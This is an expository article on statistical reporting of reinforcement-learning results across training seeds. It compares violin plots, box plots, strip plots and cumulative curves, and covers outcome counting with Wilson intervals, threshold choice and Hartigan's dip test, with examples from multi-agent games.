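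Peaks that look obvious may fail a statistical test, even with more data. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, the returns of three algorithms seemed to form two clusters over 16 runs each, but a test for two peaks supported this for only two of the algorithms.

### Cutting off the tails

The simplest way to keep a violin from showing impossible scores is to end it at the lowest and highest run scores. Matplotlib's *boxplot vs violin*, a documentation example for a Python plotting library, refers to this range when it describes violins as showing "the whole range of the data".

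For the ten runs, the violin would then have flat ends at 8 and 96. At 96 it would still have 99% of its greatest width, which correctly suggests that many runs scored close to the top. Cutting the violin off makes it look more plausible but no more accurate, because the smoothing in the middle remains. The cut removes about 45% of the estimated density, and four fifths of the remaining area is between 12 and 88, where there were no runs.

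An advantage of ending the violin at 0 and 100 instead is that these limits come from the game and do not depend on the group's particular runs. Either way, the caption should give the cutoffs, because readers might otherwise mistake a flat end for a real cluster of scores at the limit.

### Equal widths and unequal numbers of runs

Violins usually appear side by side for comparison, and the software must set the width of each. Hintze and Nelson gave every violin the same maximum width. This makes the shapes easy to compare, but a violin drawn from five runs is as wide at its widest point as one drawn from five hundred.

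They noticed a related problem in their own demonstration, which used 10,000 simulated values from each of three distributions. The two-peaked violin looked as if it contained less data than the bell-shaped one. Giving all violins the same area fixes that illusion but doesn't show how many runs each contains. Software can scale the area by the number of runs, but printing the number under each violin is easier.

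### Why a box plot cannot show two peaks

A box plot has a box from the 25th percentile to the 75th, with a line at the median. Whiskers extend to the furthest scores within 1.5 box lengths of the box, and any scores beyond them appear as separate points, called outliers.

For the ten runs, the usual interpolation puts the box between 31 and 92.75, with the median at 90.5. The whiskers reach 8 and 96, and no run counts as an outlier. A second set of scores, 8, 17, 26, 46, 90, 91, 92, 93, 94 and 96, has an identical box plot, even though its weaker runs are spread out instead of clustered around 10. The plot marks the boundaries between quarters of the data but doesn't show how the runs are arranged inside each quarter, including whether they are evenly spread or leave a gap.

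Hintze and Nelson compared a distribution with peaks at −5 and 5 to one spread evenly from −10 to 10. Even with 10,000 values from each, box plots did not distinguish the two, while violin plots did so easily.

A box plot can also change abruptly when one run changes. If the run that scored 12 had scored 92 instead, the box would shrink to between 88.5 and 92.75, and the two remaining failures would become outliers. Two methods with these two sets of results would differ in only one run out of ten, but the first would appear to vary widely and the second would appear reliable apart from two outliers.

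When most runs fail completely, the box in a box plot can collapse to a line. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a layout of the cooking game Overcooked in which neither agent can prepare a dish alone, with 25 seeds for each of five methods. For every method, the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile were all 0. A box plot of these results would show a line at zero and mark every run that learned anything as an outlier.

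Shcherbinin and colleagues call these distributions "super-bimodal", but the term is too strong for at least one of them. One method had a mean return of 4.77 over 25 runs, for a total of about 119. Its best run scored 117, so the other 24 runs added only about 2. That single success may or may not belong to a second group. A violin plot would be no better than the box plot here, because Scott's rule gives a bandwidth of 12 and the shape would extend down to −24, although no run scored below 0.

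### Dots, bins and cumulative curves

A strip plot draws one dot per run along the score axis, without smoothing, so readers can see how many runs there were. For the ten-run example, it shows three dots near 10 and seven near 92. Its main weakness is that dots overlap when runs have similar scores, so researchers usually shift them slightly sideways. With several hundred runs, the dots become hard to tell apart, and a violin plot or histogram is more useful.

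A histogram requires a choice of bins instead of a bandwidth. If the bins are ten points wide and start at 0, the failure at 8 falls into one bin and those at 10 and 12 into the next. If the bins start at 5, all three fall into the same bin. The gap in the middle appears either way, but smaller features often depend on where the bins start.

A cumulative curve avoids both choices. At each score, its height is the share of runs at or below that score. For the ten runs, it climbs to 0.3 between 8 and 12, stays level until 88 and then climbs to 1 at 96. The level stretch means that no run scored between 12 and 88, and its height is the share of runs that failed. Two groups appear as two steep sections instead of two peaks, so readers who are used to looking for peaks may need a moment to see them.

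Performance profiles are the same curve upside down, showing the share of runs above each score. The profile for the ten runs is level at 0.7 between 12 and 88. If no score is negative, the area under the profile equals the mean, which is 67.4 here. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) recommends a third version, the quantile function, which puts the share of runs on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical one. A higher curve then means a better algorithm, as most readers expect. The paper also recommends confidence intervals around the curve. These are wide with only ten runs, where a 95% confidence band for the entire true cumulative curve extends 41 percentage points above and below the observed one.

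The profiles for the Flatland train experiment in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* show the independent learners consistently below VDN and QMIX. They also show that no algorithm brought a large share of the trains to their destinations, which readers could easily miss in a plot of relative scores.

A profile pooled over several tasks mixes variation between runs with differences between tasks. Suppose one method always scores 10 on one task and 92 on another, while a second method fails in half its runs on both tasks. Their pooled profiles have the same flat stretch, even though only the second method's scores vary between runs of the same task. To show variation between runs, a researcher has to draw a separate profile for each task.

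Kale, Kay and Hullman tested how people read eight chart designs, including density curves and dotplots, and found that the designs that gave the least biased estimates of an effect were not the ones that led to the best decisions. The dots in their experiment stood for equal shares of a known distribution, so it did not test smooth curves drawn from very few runs, which are the main problem here. For small samples, the case for dots rests mainly on the arithmetic of smoothing. Below about 30 runs, a strip plot with a mark for the mean is the safer choice. Above that, a violin with the dots drawn on top lets readers check the curve against the data.

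### Fifty dots behind one mean

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* shows what a strip plot can add when there are many runs. In one of its tasks, a single agent treats a simulated patient, who begins a lasting recovery only after the agent visits certain gene sites in the right order. Ordinary Q-learning gets no information about how much of the sequence it has completed. Over 50 seeds, its mean final return was 32.0, compared with 83.6 for the new method.

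The paper plots each seed's final return as a dot. The dots for the 32.0 result form a dense cluster of low returns and a broad band of higher ones. In 16 of the 50 runs, the trained agent completed the sequence in at most 15% of its episodes. The higher group is too spread out to form a second sharp peak, so a violin with a large bandwidth might show only a long tail.

The dots also support a stronger comparison than the means do. In a second task, controlling traffic lights, every run of the new method finished above every run of three of its competitors.

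A plot of all 50 runs shows them at only one moment. In the patient task, a deep Q-learning agent that could see its last four observations was still unstable when training ended. During the last 20 of 501 checkpoints, 39 of its 50 runs fell at least once from triggering recovery in 90% or more of their test episodes to 20% or less. The paper reduces this problem by smoothing the returns over time before plotting them, but the dots for this agent still depend partly on when training stopped.

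### A published violin, and what its points are

Formanek, Jeewa and colleagues (2023) use violin plots for multi-agent data in *Off-the-Grid MARL*. They released recordings of agents playing cooperative games, which other researchers can use to train new agents without running the games. Each game has Good, Medium and Poor recordings, sorted by the quality of the joint policy that produced them. One figure has a violin for each quality level in two environments, a large StarCraft battle and a simulated robot with different agents controlling its parts.

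According to its caption, the figure's violins show the distribution of episode returns, so each data point is one episode, although the figure looks like a comparison of three methods over many runs. A wide violin could come from one team whose results vary from game to game, or from several teams that each play consistently at different levels. A violin with two bulges would be just as ambiguous. The caption gives neither the number of episodes nor the number of trained teams, and the accompanying text refers to "expected episode returns", which would normally mean averages.

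The figure still suits its purpose. In the longer version of the paper, Formanek and colleagues complain that earlier work gave little information about what its recordings contained, such as the spread of episode returns, and the violins supply that information. The ranking of the three levels is not a finding, because the recordings were sorted by quality to begin with. The figure also doesn't show how reliably a new team would learn. Formanek and colleagues switch to performance profiles with 95% bands when they compare learning algorithms.

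The same question arises for single agents. Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents inside neural networks that imitate the pole-balancing game CartPole, then tested them in the real game. For each density curve, they trained ten agents in each of 40 environments and tested each agent for ten episodes, which gave 4,000 test results from 400 training runs.

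Plotting episodes also affects the smoothing. Scott's rule counts every point as a separate observation, so replacing one point per agent with ten cuts the bandwidth by 37% if the standard deviation stays the same. The curve then shows finer detail, as if there had been ten times as many runs, although episodes played by the same agent are not independent evidence about training. This does little harm with 400 runs. With five runs and a hundred episodes each, the violin would have 500 points, well above the 30-observation guideline, but only five independent training results.

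## Counting the outcomes that runs reach

In the example's ten runs, seven teams learned the game and averaged 92, while three failed and averaged 10. Researchers who favour counting would report this first. They argue that when runs end in different joint behaviours, the main result is the share of runs that reached each one, and that scores should come second, reported separately for each group.

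A reader can compute the mean from such a summary (0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 10 = 67.4) but can't recover the groups from the mean. The summary also shows whether a new version of the method fails less often or plays better when it succeeds, whereas the mean combines the two effects.

*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) studies games in which a sender with private information picks a signal, and a receiver sees the signal and acts on it. For each algorithm, the paper first reports the share of 50 runs that ended close to an equilibrium, and then the median number of updates that the successful runs needed. In one game, whose only equilibrium requires the players to randomise, one algorithm converged in all 50 runs and the other three converged in none.

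The median number of updates needed to reach the equilibrium can mislead if the share of runs that reach it isn't also reported. In a larger version of that game, the successful algorithm needed a median of 201 updates from random starting points and 9,936.5 from points near the equilibrium. Random starts look about fifty times faster, but their median leaves out the 18% of runs that never reached the equilibrium, while all the runs that started nearby reached it.

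### The probability of entering a basin

The share of runs that reach an outcome is an estimate of a probability. Shcherbinin and colleagues define it as follows:

```
p_entry(A, T; W) = Pr( φ_T ∈ B_W )
```

A is the learning algorithm, and φ_T is the policy weights of all the agents after T updates. The researcher chooses a criterion W, such as the highest payoff, that selects one or more target equilibria. B_W is a region around the targets from which ordinary policy-gradient learning provably converges to one of them. It lies inside the full basin of attraction, so a run can be heading to a target before it enters B_W.

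The share of runs that reach an outcome therefore means little without the number of updates. In the larger signaling game, none of the runs that started near the equilibrium had converged after 2,000 updates, but all had after 12,000.

The share of runs that converge also depends on where they start. In a signaling game with several equilibria, one algorithm converged in 56% of runs that started near a chosen equilibrium and in 82% of runs that started at random. Sahitaj and colleagues suggest that some of the runs that started near the equilibrium got stuck close to a point that was not an equilibrium.

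The criterion W determines what counts as success. In games with several equilibria, Sahitaj and colleagues count a run if it approaches any equilibrium in which no agent randomises. A share of 100% then shows that learning settles, but not which equilibrium it settles on. Shcherbinin and colleagues count only runs that reach one of the equilibria they want the agents to reach.

Researchers usually can't compute B_W for neural networks, so they sort runs by something they can observe, such as how often the agents cooperate after training or whether the return passes a threshold.

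### The Wilson interval

Suppose that runs are independent and that each reaches the outcome with the same probability p. If x of n runs reach it, the observed share is p̂ = x/n. The usual textbook interval, called the Wald interval, is:

```
p̂ ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ),     z = 1.96 for 95%
```

This formula estimates the standard error from the observed share, and the estimate is poor when there are few runs or when the share is close to 0 or 1. If all ten runs succeed, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has zero width.

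The statistician Edwin Wilson proposed a better method in 1927. It keeps every value of p for which the observed share would not be surprising, and it calculates the standard error from that p instead of from p̂:

```
| p̂ − p |  ≤  z × √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation for the two limits. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) gives the solution:

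```
(x + z²/2) / (n + z²)   ±   ( z√n / (n + z²) ) × √( p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n) )
```

For a 95% interval, z² is 3.84. If seven of ten runs succeed, the center of the interval is 8.92/13.84, or 0.644. The margin is 0.448 × √(0.21 + 0.096), or 0.248, so the interval runs from about 40% to 89%.

The centre is 64% instead of 70% because the formula in effect adds about 1.9 successes and 1.9 failures to the data, which pulls the estimate towards one half. The pull weakens as runs are added:

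| Successes | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 61% to 79% | 60% to 78% |

The third row shows an advantage of Wilson intervals over intervals for the mean. On PuddleWorld, ten good runs gave intervals that missed the true mean. The Wilson interval for ten successes in ten runs includes failure rates of up to 28%, so it covers the true rate of about 5%, although it can't describe failures that didn't occur in those runs.

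*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that, with samples of 20, nominal 95% Wald intervals contain the true share 85.1% of the time on average, and Wilson intervals 95.3%. These are averages over many possible true shares, and coverage for a particular share can differ. With ten runs and a true share of 70%, coverage is 84% for Wald intervals and 92% for Wilson intervals.

Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, finds that a simpler method does even better than the Wilson interval at the 95% level. This method applies the Wald formula after adding two successes and two failures to the data. For seven successes in ten runs, it gives an interval of 39% to 89%, so the choice between it and the Wilson interval hardly matters here.

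Papers should count the runs that reach an outcome, not the episodes. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* reports both counts for single agents. In its traffic-light task, agents should avoid a signal pattern that causes lasting congestion. One type of deep Q-learning agent triggered congestion in 41.3% of all test episodes, but only 24% of the 50 runs produced an agent that did so in most of its episodes. The paper gives Wilson intervals for the percentage of runs and explains that they refer to the probability that a new training seed will have that outcome. When all 50 runs have the same outcome, the interval is 92.9% to 100%.

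### Cooperation in 27% of runs or 42%

Shcherbinin and colleagues used the share of runs that reached each outcome to test whether agents cooperate more often when they account for each other's learning. Ordinary policy-gradient learning treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. The peer-aware method, Meta-MAPG, adds one correction for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates and another for how that policy affects its partner's.

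They tested the corrections separately and together on the Stag Hunt and the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the iterated game, the same two players meet repeatedly, so each can reward cooperation or punish betrayal later. Every method used the same 100 seeds. The table gives the share of runs that ended in cooperation, with 95% Wilson intervals.

| Method | Stag Hunt | Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma |
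|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% (19.3 to 36.4) | 8% (4.1 to 15.0) |
| Own-learning correction only | 27% (19.3 to 36.4) | 8% (4.1 to 15.0) |
| Peer-learning correction only | 42% (32.8 to 51.8) | 32% (23.7 to 41.7) |
| Both corrections | 42% (32.8 to 51.8) | 37% (28.2 to 46.8) |

The own-learning correction made no difference on its own, so the gain comes from the peer-learning correction. A mean would make the Stag Hunt result look minor. If every run had ended with a payoff of 4 for stag or 3 for hare, as in the version worked through earlier, the two means would be 3.27 and 3.42. The mean is still useful to someone who wants to know how much the extra cooperation raises the payoff.

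The evidence is strong for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the full method's advantage is 29 percentage points, give or take 11. It is weaker for the Stag Hunt. Shcherbinin and colleagues write that the peer-aware methods separate from the others in both games, but the Stag Hunt intervals overlap between 32.8% and 36.4%. As with means, the overlap doesn't show whether the methods differ. If the two sets of runs are treated as unrelated, the interval for the difference goes from about 2 to 28 points. An analysis that uses the shared seeds could be more precise. In a further Stag Hunt experiment with 80 seeds, the shares were 31% and 41%, and the same calculation gives −5 to 25 points.

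Their grid of 441 starting points is stronger evidence. The share of the grid that led to cooperation grew from 27.0% under ordinary learning to 42.6% under the full method. At 72 starting points, agents cooperated in at least half the seeds under the full method but in fewer than half under ordinary learning, and no starting point showed the reverse. These 72 points lie mostly along the boundary between the two basins.

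They also checked whether the new method does better only because it takes bigger steps. When they raised the learning rate of ordinary policy gradient to match the size of the peer-aware updates, it reached cooperation from only 27.2% of the grid, compared with 43.3% for the new method.

### One good run in twenty-five

The same study's Overcooked test, with 25 seeds per method, asked whether the pattern carries over to neural networks.

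| Method | Mean return | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent learning | 3.10 | 0 | 34.5 |
| Own-learning correction only | 0.06 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Peer-learning correction only | 4.77 | 0 | 117 |
| Both corrections | 2.71 | 0 | 33 |
| Both, switched off halfway | 0.21 | 0 | 2.25 |

The peer-learning correction had the highest mean, 54% above ordinary learning, but that lead came entirely from the one run that scored 117. A table with only the means would not have shown this, and would have seemed to confirm the results from the two simpler games.

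Counting successful runs reverses the order of the two methods. If a run must return at least 3 to count as having learned the task, ordinary learning succeeded in 4 of 25 runs and the peer-learning correction in 1 of 25. The Wilson intervals for these success rates are 6% to 35% and 1% to 20%, so this ranking is unreliable too. If the two methods were equally likely to succeed, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

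The mean would have been less misleading with a confidence interval. For the peer-learning correction, the 95% t-interval is −4.7 to 14.2, wide enough to show how uncertain the mean is. The count also omits how well each pair did. The pair that scored 117 had learned to deliver several soups per episode and did far better than any other. A laboratory that can do 25 runs and will keep only the best agents might care more about that run than about the success rate, so the scores within each group belong next to the count.

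Shcherbinin and colleagues draw a cautious conclusion. They call the result fragile and say it isn't evidence that their method outperforms ordinary learning.

### When the players prefer different conventions

So far, one outcome has been better than the other for everyone. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to go to the same concert, but the first prefers Bach and the second Stravinsky. Suppose that if they go to the same concert, the player who prefers it earns 3 and the other earns 1, and if they go to different concerts, both earn 0. Going to the same concert is an equilibrium whichever concert it is, because a player who switches alone earns 0. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test environments for multi-agent learning, includes a version of this game.

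If five of ten runs settle on Bach and five on Stravinsky, the result depends on whose return the researcher reports:

| Score | Values over ten runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team total | 4 in every run | 4 | 0 |
| Average of the two players | 2 in every run | 2 | 0 |
| First player | 3 in five runs, 1 in five | 2 | 1.05 |
| Second player | 1 in five runs, 3 in five | 2 | 1.05 |

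Each player's return is bimodal, with a mean of 2 that no run produces. The two conventions have the same team total, so no violin plot or confidence interval for that total could reveal them, and choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff as the target doesn't separate them either. Shcherbinin and colleagues note that criteria such as total welfare and fairness can conflict, and that choosing among them is a question of values.

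The average of the two players is the most misleading line in the table, because readers could conclude from it that each player can count on about 2. The average would also be 2 in every run if the players alternated between the concerts, which is a much fairer outcome. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, some test partners do alternate, while others stick to one composer.

The right score depends on who will use the agents. A company that owns both players and cares only about their combined earnings can report the total. If the players have different owners, each owner needs the individual returns or the share of runs that settled on each concert. If the first player gets Bach in five of ten runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the probability of that outcome is 24% to 76%.

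Even the company needs to know which convention each run learned if it plans to combine agents from different runs. A first player from a Bach run and a second player from a Stravinsky run would go to different concerts and earn nothing. This mismatch may not be visible in the scores. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that runs with similar final scores in a cooperative card game can learn very different conventions.

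Many experiments use interchangeable players, with the same learning rule, the same options and mirror-image positions. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, trained two such agents to cross a grid without colliding. One agent learned to go straight to its goal, and the other learned to wait or step aside. Reddi and Vinnicombe had expected a symmetric solution in which both agents gave way a little. Which agent got the better role was arbitrary and depended on which one happened to reach its goal first during training.

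In such a case, "agent 1" is only a label. Over many runs, agent 1 and agent 2 will have about the same mean return, and a reader might conclude that the agents share the work of avoiding each other in each run. Reddi and Vinnicombe avoid that mistake by describing the roles directly, but they don't say how many runs ended in each assignment of roles.

A researcher can also sort the players by score within each run before averaging across runs. In the concert game, the higher-scoring player then scores 3 in every run and the other scores 1, both with a standard deviation of zero. This shows that every run ends unequally and that only the winner changes. However, sorting also produces different averages for two players with equal prospects, because they rarely get exactly the same score in a run. If each player's score varies independently and normally with a standard deviation of 1, the expected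 gap is about 1.13, so a gap of that size is not evidence of unequal roles.

### Where to draw the line

The obvious objection to counting is that somebody has to decide what counts as success. In the ten-run example this is easy, since any threshold between 12 and 88 gives seven successes. But if the three weak runs had scored 60, 72 and 81, there would be no clear gap:

| Score needed for success | Original runs | Weak runs at 60, 72 and 81 |
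|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 70 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 80 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 85 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Suppose that a rival method scores 84 in every run. It beats the method in the last column by ten successes to eight if the threshold is 80, but loses by seven to none if the threshold is 85. A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the scores can therefore decide which method wins. Medical researchers face the same problem when they divide patients into "high" and "low" groups. In *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, Altman, McShane and colleagues (2012) ask researchers to describe how they chose any such cutpoint.

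In the study by Shcherbinin and colleagues, success counts failed to distinguish the methods on two of three small navigation and communication tasks and depended on the exact threshold on the third. On one task, every run of every method passed the threshold, and on another, none did. On the third, 16 to 18 of each method's 25 runs passed, but many scores lay close to the threshold of −22. Lowering it to −22.5 would have given ordinary learning at least 19 successes and the peer-learning correction at most 18.

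Counting also throws away information. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that grouping can help to present data, but they call it unnecessary for statistical analysis. *Checking assumptions*, an article on health research, reports that splitting a normally distributed variable at its median is equivalent to discarding 36% of the data.

The share of variance explained by the gap between the two group means also gives a rough test of when counting is reasonable. The share is 64% for normally distributed scores split at the median, and 75% for scores spread evenly over a range and split the same way. In the ten-run example it is 99.6%, so replacing the scores with "seven successes, three failures" loses almost none of the variance. When the share is closer to 64% than to 100%, the groups probably exist only because of the threshold, and a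 mean or a set of percentiles is a better summary.

Runs with mixed or unsettled outcomes are better counted in their own category than forced into another. In the simulated-patient task of *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, 25 of the 50 ordinary Q-learning runs produced an agent that triggered recovery in most episodes, 16 produced one that rarely did, and nine fell in between. Counting those nine as failures would hide that they had learned part of the task. In the signaling game that requires randomisation, most runs of the three unsuccessful algorithms kept changing until training stopped.

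Defenders of counting reply that researchers can fix the threshold before looking at the results and then show what happens when it changes. Shcherbinin and colleagues varied the threshold for the Stag Hunt in steps from 0.78 to 0.86, and the peer-aware methods stayed ahead at every step. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one lucky cutoff, though a wider sweep, from 0.2 to 0.9, would have been more convincing.

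A threshold fixed early can still be a poor one. For Overcooked, a pilot experiment produced a threshold of 0, and the automatic success counts in the full experiment still used it. Any pair with a return above zero therefore counted as a success, even if it earned only 0.75, probably as partial credit for handling ingredients. Shcherbinin and colleagues disclose this and direct readers to the mean returns and the distribution across seeds instead.

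## How often results across runs are skewed or bimodal

The choice between counting outcomes and reporting a mean and standard deviation depends partly on how often runs fall into separate groups. Ten runs are rarely enough to tell, because seeing the shape of a distribution takes dozens or hundreds of runs of the same experiment. The clearest examples with that many runs come from single-agent reinforcement learning.

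### A hundred single agents per task

Tanaka and Mahmood had 118 distributions of 100 runs each, one for each of their two algorithms on each of 59 tasks. They sorted the shapes by eye into roughly normal, single-peaked with a long tail, and two-peaked, then ran a Shapiro–Wilk test on each distribution. The test measures how closely the ordered scores follow the spacing expected of a normal sample. Its statistic, W, is 1 for a perfect match and lower for worse ones.

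About 32% of the 118 distributions, or roughly 38, showed no significant departure from normality at the 5% level. The test flagged the other 80 or so, but would have flagged only about six if all 118 had been normal.

Normal scores were therefore the exception for these algorithms, but a mean would not necessarily mislead in the other two thirds of cases, because with a hundred runs the test can detect a tail too slight to matter in practice. The test also doesn't distinguish a long tail from a second peak. For the ten-run example, W is 0.65. If the three weak runs had scored 60, 72 and 81, so that the scores formed one group with a tail, W would be 0.81. Both values are below 0.842, the 5% limit for ten runs, so the test rejects normality in both cases. For the same reason, the 32% figure doesn't show how many of the other distributions had two peaks.

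The shape of the distribution also depends on how a run is scored. Tanaka and Mahmood averaged each agent's return over all of training. If every agent jumps from 10 points to 92 at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere in training, they all finish at 92, but their averages are spread evenly from 10 to 92. If the agents instead learn at the same speed and some collapse just before the end, their averages are similar, but their final scores form two separate groups. Final scores could therefore be normally distributed more or less often than these averages.

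Patterson and colleagues used final scores, measured after 100,000 steps, for a thousand Mountain Car agents. The agents formed a large group and a smaller, better one. With a thousand runs, Scott's rule gives a bandwidth of only a quarter of the standard deviation, so smoothing distorts the distribution much less than it does with ten runs. Deep Q-learning's rare failures on PuddleWorld formed a long tail instead of a second peak.

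Agarwal and colleagues drew histograms of the scores of DER, another single-agent algorithm, from 100 runs on each of 26 Atari games. They describe most of these distributions as skewed, heavy-tailed or multimodal (having more than one peak). The scores on Kung Fu Master were skewed, those on Bank Heist and Frostbite had heavy tails, and those on Hero had several peaks. They judged these shapes by eye, but their judgements agree with the formal tests on the robot-control tasks. Non-normal scores are therefore common in single-agent learning, and a distribution with two peaks is one of several shapes they take.

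### Three ways for a game to end

Some of the most direct evidence in multi-agent learning comes from far fewer runs. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2022) introduces a game in which four Crewmates collect fuel for a spaceship while an Impostor, whose role is secret, tries to freeze them. From time to time, the players vote on whom to lock up. The Crewmates win by delivering enough fuel or voting out the Impostor, and the Impostor wins once only one Crewmate is still active.

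Kopparapu and colleagues trained five agents together for a billion steps in each of ten runs with different seeds. In five runs, the Impostor came to win by freezing the Crewmates. In three, the Crewmates won by voting, and in two they won mainly by delivering fuel. The runs started with a similar mix of results, then each settled quickly into one of these outcomes. Once one side was winning efficiently, the other got too little useful feedback to learn a counter-strategy. Kopparapu and colleagues call the three outcomes equilibria, by which they mean basins of attraction of the learning process, not game-theoretic equilibria.

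A plot of scores could easily show two outcomes instead of three. If the stronger side in each run wins nearly every game, the Crewmates' win rate is close to 0 in five runs and close to 1 in the other five, whether they win by voting or by delivering fuel.

The 5–3–2 split is poor evidence of how often multi-agent runs divide in general, because Kopparapu and colleagues had in effect searched for a game with several outcomes. Before the main experiment, they tried different rules and rewards, with one seed per combination, and looked for the settings that would bring out the most varied strategies.

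Whether runs divided between outcomes also depended on the design of the agents. Kopparapu and colleagues extended a standard learning algorithm, A3C, by giving it information about the players' hidden roles and distances during training and having it predict the roles. When they trained plain A3C agents on the same game ten times, the Impostor won by freezing in all ten runs. If both designs were equally likely to end that way, a difference as large as ten runs against five would occur only about 3% of the time.

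### Eleven stable states and one drift

In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied 24 agents that harvest and replant berries of five colours. Berries ripen faster when more of the field has the same colour, so all the agents gain if they settle on one colour, but they prefer different ones.

Köster and colleagues count at least 2K + 1 stable states for K colours, or at least 11 for the five colours here. In one, no colour dominates. In five, a single colour covers about 58% of the field, and in the other five it covers the whole field. Most of the starting conditions the researchers considered could not lead to those last five states.

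A game with eleven stable states won't necessarily produce a histogram of runs with eleven peaks. In a longer experiment with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, each preferring its own colour, the field gradually shifted towards the largest group's colour, and other seeds gave similar results. Populations also occasionally moved from one stable state to another during training. Final scores from such a game therefore depend partly on when the researcher stopped training.

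One plot from Köster and colleagues has two clusters, with some populations eating many berries and others few. But the researchers varied the size of the largest group across these runs, so the runs are not repeats of one experiment. A large group seemed necessary for a good harvest but didn't guarantee one. This suggests that the same setting can have two outcomes, but doesn't show how often each occurs.

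### Hartigan's dip test

The experimenters behind *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a benchmark for agents with partly conflicting interests, tested for two peaks formally. Their case arose in PlatformEcosystem, a game about a platform company and the developers who depend on it. (The paper calls it a two-agent game when discussing this result, but its specification lists one platform and four developers.)

One study trained with seven seeds, then extended the experiment to ten and reported that the returns of four algorithms had shifted down by 59% to 93%. These can't be changes in the mean over all runs, because adding three positive returns to seven lowers the mean by at most 30%. The drops are presumably from the first seven runs to the three new ones. Over 16 runs per algorithm, the returns appeared to form a low cluster, at about 2,500 to 3,400, and a high one, at about 42,000 to 117,000, with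 nothing in between.

The experimenters had a rule that they would not write about two peaks unless a test supported them. They used the dip test, which J. A. and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985. It works on the cumulative curve of the scores, which gets steeper up to a single peak and flatter after it, but has a flatter stretch between two peaks. The dip measures how badly the best single-peaked curve fits:

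```
dip = min over G of ( max over x of | F(x) − G(x) | )
```

F is the observed cumulative curve, and G can be the cumulative curve of any single-peaked distribution. To get the p-value, the researcher compares the dip with the dips of same-sized samples from a uniform distribution, in which all scores in a range are equally likely. The Hartigans chose the uniform distribution as the least favourable case, meaning the single-peaked distribution that is hardest to tell apart from one with several peaks.

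This choice makes the test conservative. In *Z-Dip*, Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) applied it at the 5% level to simulated samples of 20 to 50 values. The test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak in only 0.3% of samples from a normal distribution, and in 99.4% of samples from two equal, well-separated groups.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* reports these results:

| Algorithm and game | Runs | Dip | p-value |
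|---|---|---|---|
| MATD3, PlatformEcosystem | 16 | 0.142 | 0.0036 |
| MADDPG, PlatformEcosystem | 16 | 0.139 | 0.0050 |
| M3DDPG, PlatformEcosystem | 16 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| ISAC, joint venture | 30 | 0.055 | 0.88 |

The paper therefore claims that the returns of MATD3 and MADDPG have two peaks, and describes M3DDPG's as single-peaked with high variance. It does not classify the distribution for LOLA, the fourth algorithm whose returns had shifted.

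The last row comes from a game in which agents decide how much to invest in a joint venture and how much of the proceeds to grab. With one combination of settings, agents grabbed more on average than with neighbouring ones. The experimenters suspected that some of the thirty runs had reached a second, greedier outcome, but dropped this explanation when the test gave a p-value of 0.88. Six other combinations, with at least 22 runs each, had p-values between 0.147 and 0.993.

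### How little ten runs can show

For two tight clusters, the dip is half the share of runs in the smaller one. The observed curve jumps by the smaller cluster's full share at that cluster, then stays flat until the larger one. The curve for a single-peaked distribution with its peak at the larger cluster can't have that first jump. The closest such curve passes through the middle of the jump, which leaves an error of half the share on each side.

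If the smaller cluster has some width, the dip shrinks. In the ten-run example, the three failures are 4 points apart from lowest to highest, and the gap to the next run is 76 points:

```
dip = (0.3 / 2) × 76 / (76 + 4) = 0.1425
```

The 5% limit for ten runs is about 0.140, so the example only just passes as two-peaked. Small changes to the weak runs are enough to alter the verdict:

| Weak runs | Dip | Approximate p-value |
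|---|---|---|
| 8, 10 and 12 | 0.143 | 0.04 |
| 5, 10 and 15 | 0.132 | 0.09 |
| 8 and 10, with 12 replaced by 92 | 0.098 | 0.5 |
| 60, 72 and 81 | 0.050 | 1 |

In the second row, most readers would still see two groups, because no run scored between 15 and 88. In the third row, two of the ten runs failed, which means the dip can't exceed 0.10 and the result can't be significant, however far the failures are from the other runs.

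The test needs at least three runs in the smaller group when there are ten runs in total, and at least six when there are thirty. The next table gives the chance of drawing enough runs from both groups. The test's actual chance of success is lower if the runs within each group are spread out.

| True share of the smaller group | Ten runs | Thirty runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | over 99% |
| 30% | 62% | 92% |
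| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 7% | 7% |

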